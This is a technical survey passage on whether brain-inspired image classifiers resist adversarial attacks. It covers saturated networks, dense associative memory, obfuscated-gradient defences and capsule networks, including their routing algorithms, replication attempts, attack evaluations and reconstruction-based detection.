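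Another of their arguments concerned linear classifiers, such as the one for 3s and 7s, and did not depend on calculating gradients through a deep network. The damage an attacker can do to a linear classifier grows with the total size of its weights. Saturated networks and brains both have a few large weights and many near zero, which give a smaller total than evenly spread weights of the same overall strength. In simulations with random weights, this unevenness increased the change needed to fool a linear classifier by almost 40%. The mathematics is sound for linear classifiers, but Brendel and Bethge's saturated networks had similarly uneven weights and still fell to 1.7% and 8.4% accuracy, so the effect gave little protection in a deep network.

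### Dense associative memory as a defence

Two months before Nayebi and Ganguli's paper, Krotov and Hopfield's *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017; journal version 2018) made a related claim for a descendant of the Hopfield network. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) observed that both defences relied on strongly nonlinear neurons, which raises the question of whether both had the same flaw.

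Krotov and Hopfield reused their earlier MNIST classifier, again setting the interaction power n to 2, 3, 20 and 30. A higher n gives the best-matching memory more influence. Each of the four versions misclassified between 1.4% and 1.8% of clean test images.

One experiment started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network classified the image as a chosen digit. At n = 2 and n = 3 the results looked like speckle, while at n = 20 and n = 30 they looked like handwritten digits. The network with n = 2 was 98.5% confident about its own speckle images. The networks with n = 20 and n = 30 were about 10% confident about those images, the lowest possible with ten classes. This is a good result for recognizing unfamiliar inputs, but it covers only one kind, images produced using other networks.

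To make adversarial examples, they started from a real test digit and followed the gradient towards the network's second choice until the network rated both answers equally likely. At low n, the resulting image looked like the original with faint speckle. At n = 30, it looked like a blend of two digits, or like one digit with another faintly visible behind it. A person might also be unsure which digit such an image shows, in which case the network's uncertainty is hardly an error.

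For each network, they then altered all 10,000 test images until each lay one step beyond that network's decision boundary, and tested the other networks on the results. The network with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the images made with the n = 2 and n = 3 networks. Every network, including this one, misclassified about 99% of the images made with its own gradients, because the procedure kept altering each image until the network's answer changed.

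These experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title. The 97% applies to an attacker who has access only to a different network. The images were a mild test because they had barely crossed the decision boundary of the network that produced them, though they did transfer between n = 2 and n = 3. For an attacker with full knowledge of the n = 30 network, the evidence consists of examples in which the successful changes looked meaningful. Krotov and Hopfield set no limit on the size of a change, so they reported no robust accuracy. They also did not ask other people whether the blended images were ambiguous, and they left convolutional networks and harder datasets for later work.

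Still, the flaw in the saturated networks was probably not at work here, at least not in the same form. The search reached the boundary for practically every test image at n = 30, which it could not have done with gradients of zero. But it might have reached a distant part of the boundary and missed a closer one. Such large powers could also cause numerical problems. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Improved Robustness and Hyperparameter Selection in the Dense Associative Memory*, point out that with 10,000 neurons and n = 30, a perfect match produces an intermediate value of 10¹²⁰. The single-precision numbers common in machine learning only go up to about 10³⁸. With MNIST's 784 pixels, the value would be about 10⁸⁷ unless the program rescales the numbers first. McAlister and colleagues propose such a rescaling but did not test its effect on attacks.

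No one appears to have published a test of this classifier with attacks adapted to its design. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, from 2024, still describes the link between n and resistance to attack as something to investigate. Theorists have mostly taken the 2018 result as given and tried to explain it. In Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, a network has to recover a hidden pattern from many noisy examples, which act as its memories. The attacker replaces a share ε of the starting state with entries copied from one example. For fourth-power interactions, and one particular noise level, the network recovers the pattern as long as

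ε < α^(1/3) / (1 + α^(1/3)),

where α grows with the number of examples. At α = 1 the network tolerates the replacement of up to half the entries, and at α = 8 up to two-thirds. If the examples closely resemble the pattern, as prototypes do, ending up at one of them is already the right answer and the attack does no harm. That is a plausible reason for the robustness of prototype networks. But the model contains only one hidden pattern, so, as Thériault and Tantari acknowledge, it cannot fully describe an attack that changes one class into another.

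Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, studied memory recall while an adversary keeps corrupting entries. The guarantee covers corruption of at most 1/(2n) of the entries per round of updates, which is about 17% for n = 3 and under 2% for n = 30. The available proof therefore doesn't support the idea that robustness increases with n. It also doesn't show that a high power n makes recall fragile, because the bound is conservative and the task is not classification.

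### Seven of nine defences

The saturated networks were an early case of a common problem. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed, without proof, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong, random or too extreme to use. Attacks designed to get around these obstacles defeated six of them completely and one partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when pixel values were changed by up to about 8 on the scale of 255.

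One of the defeated defences replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which left attackers no useful gradient to follow. Its designers had measured 50% accuracy under attack, but the adapted attack reduced this to 0%. When the defence was combined with adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training alone. The masking had weakened the attacks used in training, so the network gained little protection from them.

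Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masked gradients that a designer can check for. Gradients may be masked if an attack works better with one large step than with many small ones, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, or if an attacker without access to the network does better than one with access. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes should also always succeed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read ballots, applied this last check to a network that remained 16% accurate even when the attack could change every pixel by any amount.

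The same check applies to the 30 million search steps that had seemed strong evidence for the saturated networks. Nayebi and Ganguli described no limit on how much the pixels could change, and the saturated network recognized nearly all genuine 7s, so the search could have ended at a picture of a 7. Its failure to find any image that the network would classify as a 7 was evidence of a poor search, and more steps of the same kind would not have shown that the network was robust.

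For later evaluations, Athalye and colleagues asked designers to state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, to quantify their claims, and to publish the code and the trained network. Designers should run several attacks and count an image as safe only if all of them fail on it. They also rejected limits on the attacker's computing time, since a network that takes ten times as long to attack is no more robust. Above all, they required an adaptive attack, and a new one whenever the designer changes the defence. Designers have to make it credible that no attack will work, because a single successful attack is enough to refute their claim.

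Designers have continued to fall short of this standard. A 2024 defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere combined a network's judgements of an image at several resolutions. Its designers tested it with a respected set of standard attacks, and cited as further evidence that changes which fooled it often resembled the target class. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used adaptive attacks on 100 test images and reduced its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They counted Nayebi and Ganguli's biological approach among the earlier ideas that had not worked, and called arguments from human vision "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness". One of the defence's designers found a bug in Zhang and colleagues' first version that allowed changes ten times too large, but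 the corrected attack still broke the defence.

The 2024 result also weakens the case for dense associative memory, because Krotov and Hopfield's blended digits are the same kind of evidence. They show that following the gradient at n = 30 leads to a meaningful change, but a smaller, meaningless change may exist nearby. A test adapted to this network would search from many starting points for the smallest successful change, with the large powers rescaled, and report accuracy at fixed limits on the size of the change. This would take a modest amount of work for a network with one hidden layer and 2,000 memories.

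## Capsule networks as designed and promised, 2011–2018

Capsule networks were promised to be both transparent and reliable. Each group of neurons, or capsule, was meant to represent one object or part. Their inventor, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, expected them to recognize objects from new viewpoints and to be harder to fool. Their structure also seemed to let people see how the network had put an image together. KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014) reports that he compared capsules to cortical columns, groups of closely connected cells in the brain. However, he trained them with ordinary backpropagation.

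### The complaint about pooling

A convolutional network's shared filters can detect a nose wherever it appears in the image. Many such networks then use max-pooling, which divides the map of detections into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. With two-by-two blocks, a nose in any of four positions gives the same output. After three rounds of pooling, one number covers an eight-by-eight area of positions.

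Pooling makes a convolutional network less sensitive to small shifts, but Hinton called it "a big mistake" and its success "a disaster". Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang argued in *Transforming Auto-encoders* (2011) that repeated pooling makes it impossible to compute the exact spatial relationship between a nose and a mouth, which a network needs to tell two faces apart. *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) describes a related failure, the "Picasso problem", in which a network labels a picture as a face although the eyes, nose and mouth are in the wrong places. In the lecture slides *Does the Brain do Inverse Graphics?*, Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues called convolutional networks "doomed", though they conceded that overlapping the pooling blocks reduces the loss of position.

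Hinton proposed instead to keep the position and make it explicit. A capsule for noses should output the probability that a nose is present, which stays the same as the nose moves, and a set of numbers for its pose (position, size and orientation), which change with it. The 2011 paper included a way to make such numbers represent the pose. The researchers gave a network of 30 capsules an image of a digit and a known shift. Each capsule computed a position (x, y), the program added the shift to it, and the capsule then drew its share of the shifted image. The network could draw the correct image only if x and y followed the position of something in the original, and they did.

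This training gave x and y a definite meaning, but someone had to supply the shift. The 2017 and 2018 networks could be trained without that information. However, nothing in the 2017 network's training tied any particular number to position, and the 2018 network encouraged such a link for only two numbers, in the votes for its final layer.

### A parse tree for each image

A parse tree shows how a whole divides into parts, as a sentence divides into phrases and words. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) assumed that human vision builds such a tree each time the eyes rest on a scene, and they designed their network to do the same. Each active capsule represents a part or a whole, and a strong link to a capsule in the layer above shows which whole a part belongs to. The weights stay fixed after training, but the active capsules and strong links differ from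 image to image, so each image gets its own tree.

If this worked, a person could see that one capsule had found a mouth, at a certain place and angle, and that the mouth belonged to a particular face. Each capsule and link would have its own explanation, which is Lipton's decomposability. Sabour and colleagues argued mainly from accuracy and generalization, but De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues argue for transparency directly, suggesting that networks would be easier to interpret if they processed images as people do. The argument holds only if each capsule responds to a part that people recognize, so that the tree can be labeled, and each part sends most of its output to a single parent, so that the links form a tree.

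### From pixels to votes

The 2017 network for handwritten digits starts with an ordinary convolutional layer, which detects local features. The next layer has 1,152 primary capsules, 32 at each point of a six-by-six grid, and each outputs a vector of eight numbers. The top layer has ten digit capsules, one per class, and each outputs a vector of sixteen numbers. The parse tree therefore has only one level of branches, which connect small fragments directly to whole digits.

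The direction of a capsule's vector represents the properties of its part, and its length represents the probability that the part is present. A length used as a probability can't exceed 1, so each capsule j "squashes" its total input sⱼ:

vⱼ = (|sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²)) · (sⱼ / |sⱼ|).

The first factor sets the length and the second keeps the direction. An input of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, one of length 1 to 0.5, and one of length 10 to 0.99.

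Each primary capsule i predicts the output of every digit capsule j by multiplying its own vector uᵢ by a learned matrix. The prediction, or vote, is ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ. The matrix should hold what the network has learned about how the part relates to the whole, for example where a 2 must be, and at what angle, if this stroke is its tail. The digit capsule's total input is a weighted sum of the votes,

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ,

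where the coupling coefficient cᵢⱼ is the share of capsule i's output that goes to capsule j. These shares are the links of the parse tree.

### Routing by agreement

Training doesn't fix the coupling coefficients. The network works them out afresh for each image, using a score bᵢⱼ for every pair of capsules, which starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Turn the scores into shares that add up to one for each lower capsule: cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ).
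2. Add up the weighted votes to get sⱼ.
3. Squash sⱼ to get vⱼ.
4. Add the agreement between vote and output to the score: bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ.

The dot product in the last step is large when the vote points the same way as the parent's output. A part therefore sends more of its output to a parent that received similar votes from other parts. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, recorded for an online course, Hinton explained that agreement is informative because two parts are very unlikely to match on many numbers by accident.

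Suppose there are two lower capsules, or children, and two possible parents, A and B. Both children vote (1, 0) for A. For B, one votes (0, 1) and the other (0, −1). All scores start at zero, so every coupling is 0.5. Parent A receives 0.5 × (1, 0) twice, which makes (1, 0), and squashing gives (0.5, 0). The votes for B cancel. Each child's agreement with A is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and with B it is 0, so the coupling to A rises to e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1), or about 0.62. The next rounds work in the same way:

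| Round | Coupling of each child to A | Coupling to B | Length of A's output | Length of B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 |

Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds of routing. In this example, A is ahead of B after the first round, before any coupling has changed, because vectors that agree add up to a longer vector. The later rounds strengthen A and make the links easier to read.

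With ten parents, each coupling starts at 0.1. If a child's votes have length 1 and its agreement is zero with all but one parent, two updates add less than 2 to that parent's score. The final coupling with that parent is then below e² / (e² + 9), or about 0.45. The network can sharpen the links by learning longer votes, but the procedure doesn't require this, so three rounds don't guarantee a clear tree.

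Routing resembles attention in a transformer, since both use a softmax over dot products. Attention divides each token's weight among the tokens it draws on, whereas routing divides each capsule's output among its possible parents.

### Margin loss and reconstruction

Backpropagation trains the matrices through all the rounds of routing. The loss for each digit k is

Lₖ = Tₖ max(0, 0.9 − |vₖ|)² + 0.5 (1 − Tₖ) max(0, |vₖ| − 0.1)²,

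where Tₖ is 1 if the digit is in the image and 0 if it isn't. A length of 0.7 costs 0.04 if the digit is present and 0.18 if it is absent. Each digit has its own loss, so the network can report two digits at once, which a softmax over the classes would discourage.

This loss doesn't make the length a calibrated probability. If a digit were present in half of a set of identical-looking images, a length of about 0.63, not 0.5, would minimize the average loss, because the loss penalizes missed digits more than false alarms.

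A second training task is reconstruction. The program sets every digit capsule except the correct one to zero, and an ordinary three-layer network, the decoder, is trained to redraw the image from the sixteen remaining numbers. The squared pixel error, multiplied by 0.0005, is added to the loss. The capsule therefore has to encode how the digit looks as well as which digit it is. Later researchers used the reconstructions to look for adversarial images.

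### What the 2017 network achieved

Sabour and colleagues tested the network on ordinary MNIST digits and on pairs of digits printed on top of each other, whose bounding boxes overlapped by 80% on average. They varied the number of routing rounds and trained some versions without reconstruction:

| Network | Routing rounds | Reconstruction | Error on MNIST | Error on overlapping digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
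| Ordinary convolutional | none | no | 0.39% | 8.1% |
| Capsule | 1 | no | 0.34% | not reported |
| Capsule | 1 | yes | 0.29% | 7.5% |
| Capsule | 3 | no | 0.35% | not reported |
| Capsule | 3 | yes | 0.25% | 5.2% |

The 0.25% error was very low for such a shallow network, but on 10,000 test images it means 25 mistakes, compared with 39 for the ordinary network. Without reconstruction, extra routing made no difference on MNIST. The ordinary network had no reconstruction task, although one could attach a decoder to it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the capsules. The result on overlapping digits is stronger evidence for routing. Going from one round of routing to three, with reconstruction in both cases, cut the error from 7.5% to 5.2%. The ordinary network had more than twice as many parameters as the capsule network.

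"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" tested how well a capsule network and an ordinary network of similar size recognized digits from new viewpoints. Both were trained on digits placed at random positions and tested on affNIST, in which the digits are also slightly distorted by shifts, rotations and shears. The capsule network's training was stopped early, at 99.23% accuracy on the kind of image used in training, to match the ordinary network's 99.22%. On affNIST, the capsule network scored 79% and the ordinary one 66%, a large gap against a properly matched baseline.

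The results on photographs were much weaker. An ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, which Sabour and colleagues compared to the results of the first convolutional networks on that dataset. They attributed the error partly to the backgrounds, since a capsule network works best when it can account for everything in the image.

The finding most relevant to transparency is that individual numbers in a digit capsule's sixteen-number vector seemed to control visible features of the digit. Sabour and colleagues took the vector of the correct capsule, changed one number in steps of 0.05 over a range from −0.25 to 0.25, and used the decoder to turn each altered vector into an image. One of the sixteen numbers almost always seemed to control the digit's width. Others seemed to control stroke thickness, skew, or a detail such as the size of the loop in a 6. The researchers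 printed six examples and gave two of them double labels, such as "scale and thickness".

Sabour and colleagues' evidence was therefore their visual judgement of decoder drawings. They didn't measure the widths, ask other people to label the pictures, or report how many of the 160 numbers in the ten digit capsules had a clear meaning. Krotov and Hopfield had at least counted how many of their memories favoured a single class. Sabour and colleagues also didn't try the procedure on an ordinary network with a decoder, which might have produced similar pictures. The drawings show what information a capsule holds about a digit, but they don't explain the network's choice of class, which depends only on the vector's length. The procedure covers only the digit capsules, and Sabour and colleagues did not say what any of the 1,152 primary capsules at the lower level of the parse tree stood for.

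### Matrix capsules in 2018

In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (2018), Hinton, Sabour and Frosst criticized their own earlier design. They wrote that its squashing function was unprincipled and left the routing with no sensible quantity to minimize, and that its measure of agreement barely distinguished a good match from a very good one.

In the new design, each capsule has a separate activation probability a and a four-by-four pose matrix M. It votes by multiplying its pose by a learned matrix, Vᵢⱼ = MᵢWᵢⱼ. If a change of viewpoint multiplies every part's pose by the same matrix T, each vote becomes TMᵢWᵢⱼ, which is T times the old vote, so votes that agreed before still agree. The network would recognize the object from the new angle without further training.

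Routing now uses expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for finding clusters. Each higher capsule is a cluster of votes, with a mean μ and a spread σ for each of the sixteen entries. One step calculates the mean and spread from the votes, weighted by how strongly each belongs to the cluster. It also sets the capsule's activation to

a = sigmoid(λ(βₐ − Σ (βᵤ + log σ) R)),

where the sum runs over the sixteen entries, R is the total weight of the assigned votes, βₐ and βᵤ are learned, and λ rises on a fixed schedule. The other step reassigns each vote, giving more weight to active clusters whose mean is close to it. Tight clusters win easily. Halving the spread of every entry adds 16 × log 2 × R, or about 11R, to the expression that λ multiplies. Both steps lower the same energy-like quantity, so this routing has some of the algorithmic transparency of a Hopfield network,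 where a person can also say what the settling achieves.

The pose matrices don't necessarily describe poses. The paper says only that they "could learn to represent" the relation between object and viewer, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues note that the design doesn't force the matrices to take an interpretable geometric form. The researchers encouraged only two of the sixteen entries to represent something specific, in this case position. In the votes for the final layer, the program adds each capsule's row and column in the image to those two entries.

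The main test was smallNORB, a set of greyscale photographs of toys in five classes, taken from many directions, with different toys for training and testing. The capsule network's error rate was 1.8%, or 1.4% when the researchers averaged its answers over several crops of each image. The best earlier result was 2.56%, so the error rate fell by the reported 45% with averaging and by 30% without it. The researchers' own convolutional baseline had an error rate of 5.2% with 4.2 million parameters, compared with 310,000 parameters for the capsule network.

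Routing clearly mattered in this system, whose error was 9.7% with one round, 1.8% with three and 3.9% with five. So did the new network's "spread loss", which pushes the correct class's activation above the others by a growing margin. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the network's error was 5.8%, slightly worse than the convolutional baseline, so some of its advantage depended on a loss that isn't specific to capsules.

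"Matrix Capsules with EM Routing" (2018) tested a capsule network and a conventional baseline on new viewpoints. Both were trained on toys seen from six of the eighteen directions around them, and the capsule network's training stopped when its error on those directions matched the baseline's 3.7%. On new directions, the capsule network's error was 13.5% and the baseline's 20%. In a similar test with new camera heights, the errors were 12.3% and 17.8%. The capsule network made about 30% fewer errors than the baseline in both tests, which supports the design, but its error still more than tripled on new directions. If its capsules had encoded pose as the theory describes, a new direction should have made much less difference.

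Hinton had suggested in 2014 that capsules might be harder to fool, and in 2018 he and his colleagues tested this with white-box attacks that follow the sign of the gradient, in one large step or several small ones. The capsule network kept much more of its accuracy than the convolutional baseline. Under the one-step attack, its accuracy never fell below chance (20% with five classes), while the baseline's did. Hinton and his colleagues also checked for the gradient problem that Brendel and Bethge had found in Nayebi and Ganguli's work. The capsule network had fewer zero gradients than the baseline, and its gradients were only about a hundred times smaller.

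That check rules out the crudest form of gradient masking. But when Hinton and colleagues made adversarial images with one convolutional network and tested them on the capsule network and a second convolutional network, the capsule network did not do noticeably better than the second convolutional network. If its decision boundaries had been further from the images, it should have resisted these too. This suggests that the routing procedure made it hard to find a good direction for attacks on the capsule network. The researchers didn't adapt an attack to the routing, as others later did, or compare their network with an adversarially trained one.

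### What the public heard

Hinton had been promoting capsules for years before the press took notice in November 2017. In the course interview, recorded before the 2017 paper came out, he said of his papers on the idea that "they all get rejected". In the New York Times article *A new way for machines to see, in Toronto*, Cade Metz wrote that if a neural network sees in two dimensions, "a capsule network can see it in three". He described the aim as recognizing a coffee cup from any angle after learning it from only one. The published evidence covered distorted digits and toys, and the network tested on toys had trained on views from six directions rather than one.

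Business coverage made bolder claims. In AIwire's *AI’s Cool New Thing* (2017), a software company executive predicted that capsule networks "will make AI usable and ubiquitous". He thought each capsule had a built-in template of its object, such as a mouth or nose, which would reduce the need for data. But the 2017 network learned its capsules from 60,000 labelled digits and had no such templates.

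Hinton's remarks were mixed. According to University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017), he told the New York Times, "History is going to repeat itself," then added, "I think." At a Google conference in Toronto, he called capsules "much more robust" than existing methods, but University of Toronto's *How U of T's 'godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI* also quotes his warning that "until it works on large datasets, you shouldn't believe it." The 2018 paper ended with a plan to build a more efficient version and try it on ImageNet.

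## Capsule networks under replication, 2018–2026

Hinton and colleagues published no code with their 2018 paper on matrix capsules, so checking its results on smallNORB, the photographs of toys, meant rebuilding the network from the description. Early attempts fell well short of those results. *Matrix Capsule With EM Routing Reproduce Report* (2017), written while the paper was still a conference submission, records a best accuracy of 91.8%. In *Avoiding Implementation Pitfalls of "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing"*, Gritzman (2019) compared three public versions, whose best accuracies ranged from 89.5% to 91.8%. All three scored below the 94.8% that the original paper reported for an ordinary convolutional baseline. Gritzman's own version reached 95.4%.

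Gritzman rebuilt a small version of the network, with 68,000 parameters, and it scored 95.4% on smallNORB. Hinton and colleagues had reported 97.8% for the same configuration, so the rebuilt network made about twice as many errors. The better-known figure of 98.6% is not a fair comparison because it comes from the full-sized network with averaging over several crops. The replication was a partial success, since the rebuilt network still did slightly better than a baseline with about sixty times as many parameters but no longer beat the best earlier result. Its accuracy also depended on the number of routing rounds, at 86.2% with one, 95.4% with two and 93.7% with three.

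### What went wrong in the rebuilt versions

Gritzman described three pitfalls. One arises when a parent capsule receives votes from only one child. The votes then have zero spread, and the calculation breaks down because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The case is also awkward in principle, because a single vote has no other vote to agree with. In Gritzman's network, the calculation broke down consistently with three or more rounds. He prevented this by adding 0.0001 to every variance.

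The formula for a parent's activation also multiplies by the total weight of the votes assigned to it. That total averages 2 or 3 in the lower layers but about 80 in the final layer, because each parent there can receive votes from 400 children. As a result, the formula can push activations to 0 or 1 in one layer and hardly change them in another, which may stop the network from learning. Gritzman divided each total by the average for its layer.

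The remaining pitfall was a mistake in public implementations that he reviewed. A child is supposed to divide its vote among all the parents that cover its part of the image. These implementations divided the vote separately at each position, so parents in different places never competed for the same child. This competition is meant to give each child a single parent, so the implementations lacked the design's central feature. Hinton and his co-authors had clarified the point in reply to a question on a review website.

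### Shifted, rotated and overlapping digits

The best evidence for the 2017 capsule network was its lead over a convolutional network on affNIST, a dataset of distorted digits. In 2021, Gu, Tresp and Hu showed in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* that this convolutional network was a weak baseline. They built another convolutional network with the same convolutional layers as the capsule network, followed by global average pooling, which replaces each filter's map of detections with its average over the whole image. They also removed or changed parts of the capsule network. As in the original test, they stopped training when the networks had matching accuracy on undistorted digits.

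| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on affNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network from the 2017 comparison | 35.4 million | 66% |
| 2017 capsule network | 13.5 million | 79% |
| The same without routing | 13.5 million | 81.8% |
| Capsule network with shared matrices | 7.5 million | 89.0% |
| The same without routing | 7.5 million | 93.2% |
| Ordinary network with global average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

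"Without routing" means every vote counts equally. Routing lowered accuracy in both pairs, by about three and four points. Sharing transformation matrices among the primary capsules raised accuracy much more than removing routing did. Gu and colleagues point out that a capsule network with shared matrices and no routing essentially performs a convolution followed by global average pooling. The capsule network therefore improved as it became more like the kind of network Hinton had called doomed. Pooling discards a digit's position, which helps on affNIST because position doesn't affect the label there.

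The 2017 comparison was also flawed because the capsule network used filters nine pixels wide, while the ordinary network used filters five pixels wide. When both used five-pixel filters, the capsule network's lead shrank to four points, 70% to 66%, and with three-pixel filters it trailed, 61% to 65%. Gu and colleagues attribute the original gap to filter size, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the capsule network still led by nine points with seven-pixel filters.

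Capsules did better on pairs of overlapping digits, where routing raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.3%. The network with global average pooling did much worse than the capsule network, since averaging over the whole image mixes the two digits. A different ordinary network, with large filters and fully connected layers, beat the capsule network by 97.1% to 95.2%. The researchers concede that no single ordinary network beat the capsule network on every task, so capsules can fairly be defended as the more versatile design. However, routing helped on only one of the two tests, although the original paper had presented it as the source of both advantages.

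### The readable numbers without the routing

Gu and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Sabour and colleagues had changed one number in a digit capsule and redrawn the digit, but they included ordinary networks with a decoder. When an ordinary network's decoder received all 160 numbers, changing any one of them hardly altered the picture. Changing a number altered the picture more when the decoder received only the sixteen numbers for the correct class. The effect became strong when the researchers also added the squashing function, which made the network the same as a capsule network without routing.

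They also measured how strongly each property of an image was concentrated in a few of the sixteen numbers. For rotation, they turned an image through a range of angles, recorded how much each number varied, and calculated how far the pattern differed from an even spread. The score is zero if all the numbers vary equally and highest if only one varies. The version without routing scored 0.0325 for rotation and 0.319 for vertical shifts, while the full capsule network scored 0.0031 and 0.046. The full network also scored lower on the other four properties. The readable numbers therefore come from squashing and class-specific reconstruction, both of which can be added to an ordinary network.

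All these scores are low. A property that affected only one of a capsule's sixteen numbers would score about 2.8 (the natural logarithm of 16). When a digit turned or moved, nearly all the numbers in its capsule changed, even though changing one number by hand could produce a tidy change in the drawing. The drawings show how the decoder uses a number, which is weaker evidence of what the number represents.

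### Four attacks on four datasets

Hinton and colleagues had tested matrix capsules only with simple attacks. In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) used more varied attacks on networks with routing by agreement. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). On each dataset, the accuracy of the capsule and convolutional networks on clean images differed by at most 0.25 points.

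The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The boundary attack, which uses no gradients, starts from a misclassified image and moves at random along the decision boundary towards the original. DeepFool treats the network as approximately linear and steps to the nearest boundary, accepting any wrong label. The universal attack searches for a single change that makes the network misclassify about half of all images. The table gives the average size of the changes, so larger numbers mean the network was harder to fool.

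| Attack | Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | Convolutional | 1.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Capsule | 1.82 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Boundary | Convolutional | 3.07 | 1.24 | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| Boundary | Capsule | 3.26 | 0.93 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepFool | Convolutional | 1.07 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| DeepFool | Capsule | 2.02 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
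| Universal | Convolutional | 6.71 | 2.61 | 2.46 | 2.45 |
| Universal | Capsule | 11.45 | 5.31 | 8.59 | 2.70 |

Fooling the capsule network took a larger change to the image than fooling the convolutional network in nine of the sixteen comparisons. On MNIST the capsule network held up better against all four attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it did so only against the universal attack. Michels and colleagues concluded that capsule networks can be fooled as easily as convolutional ones, which fits their results on CIFAR-10 better than those on MNIST.

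The DeepFool results probably overstate the capsule networks' robustness. DeepFool accepts any wrong label, so it should need smaller changes to an image than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which here had to produce a particular label. DeepFool did need smaller changes on every convolutional network, but on three of the four capsule networks the Carlini–Wagner attack found smaller ones on average. DeepFool must therefore have missed closer decision boundaries on many of those images, which would happen if routing made the gradients misleading.

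### Detecting attacks by redrawing the image

In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) tried to detect attacks that had already succeeded. The capsule network already had a decoder that could redraw the image from the winning capsule. If an attacker has made the network read a 6 as a 1, the decoder tends to draw something closer to a 1, which doesn't match the input. The detector measures the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two images and flags the input if that distance exceeds a threshold, which they set so that 5% of genuine images would be flagged. They then attacked their own detector with a method that changed the label and reduced the mismatch at the same time.

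In 2019, a larger team that included the same three researchers strengthened this attack in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues). Each step of the new attack first pushes the image towards a wrong label, then adjusts it so that the decoder can redraw it well. Without this adjustment, a standard many-step attack on MNIST fooled the capsule network 99% of the time, but the detector caught practically every case. The next table gives the share of images on which the stronger attack fooled the network and escaped detection. All three networks had the same number of parameters.

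| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 37.9% | 75.5% | 97.5% |
| Convolutional, decoder sees one class | 87.7% | 86.0% | 99.5% |
| Convolutional, decoder sees everything | 70.5% | 90.0% | 99.9% |

Capsules did best on all three datasets, by a wide margin on MNIST and a negligible one on SVHN. Qin and colleagues argued that many of the undetected images made against the capsule network were not adversarial in the usual sense, because they had come to look like the wrong class. They supported this with a random sample of house numbers, but acknowledged that some of the images were ordinary adversarial examples. They did not ask people to label the images, so nobody knows how many of the 97.5% a person would also have misread.

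The detector did well on digits that the researchers had corrupted without trying to fool any network. When they altered the contrast, the capsule network misread 92% of the digits, but its detector flagged nearly all of these mistakes. The two convolutional networks made undetected mistakes on 33% and 49% of the images. On digits with simulated frost, the capsule network made almost twice as many mistakes as the others, but its detector flagged all of its mistakes. This is an advantage in recognizing unfamiliar inputs, but the published rates do not show how many correctly read digits the detector would also have rejected.

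### The vote attack

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, studied attacks on a network made by putting a capsule layer on top of ResNet-18, a standard image network. On clean CIFAR-10 images, most votes for the correct class pointed in roughly the same direction as that class's capsule. Under attack, most of them became nearly perpendicular to it and so stopped counting, while the votes for a wrong class grew stronger. Gu, Wu and Tresp could see from the votes how the attack worked, more directly than most ordinary networks allow, and they used this to design a better attack around the capsules' structure.

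They suspected that the repeated rounds of routing were obscuring the gradient, so their attack left routing out when calculating it. The attack averaged all the votes for each class, squashed the result and changed the pixels to make the correct class's average shorter relative to the others. They then tested the altered image on the complete network, with routing on. Brendel and Bethge had exposed the vulnerability of the saturated networks in much the same way.

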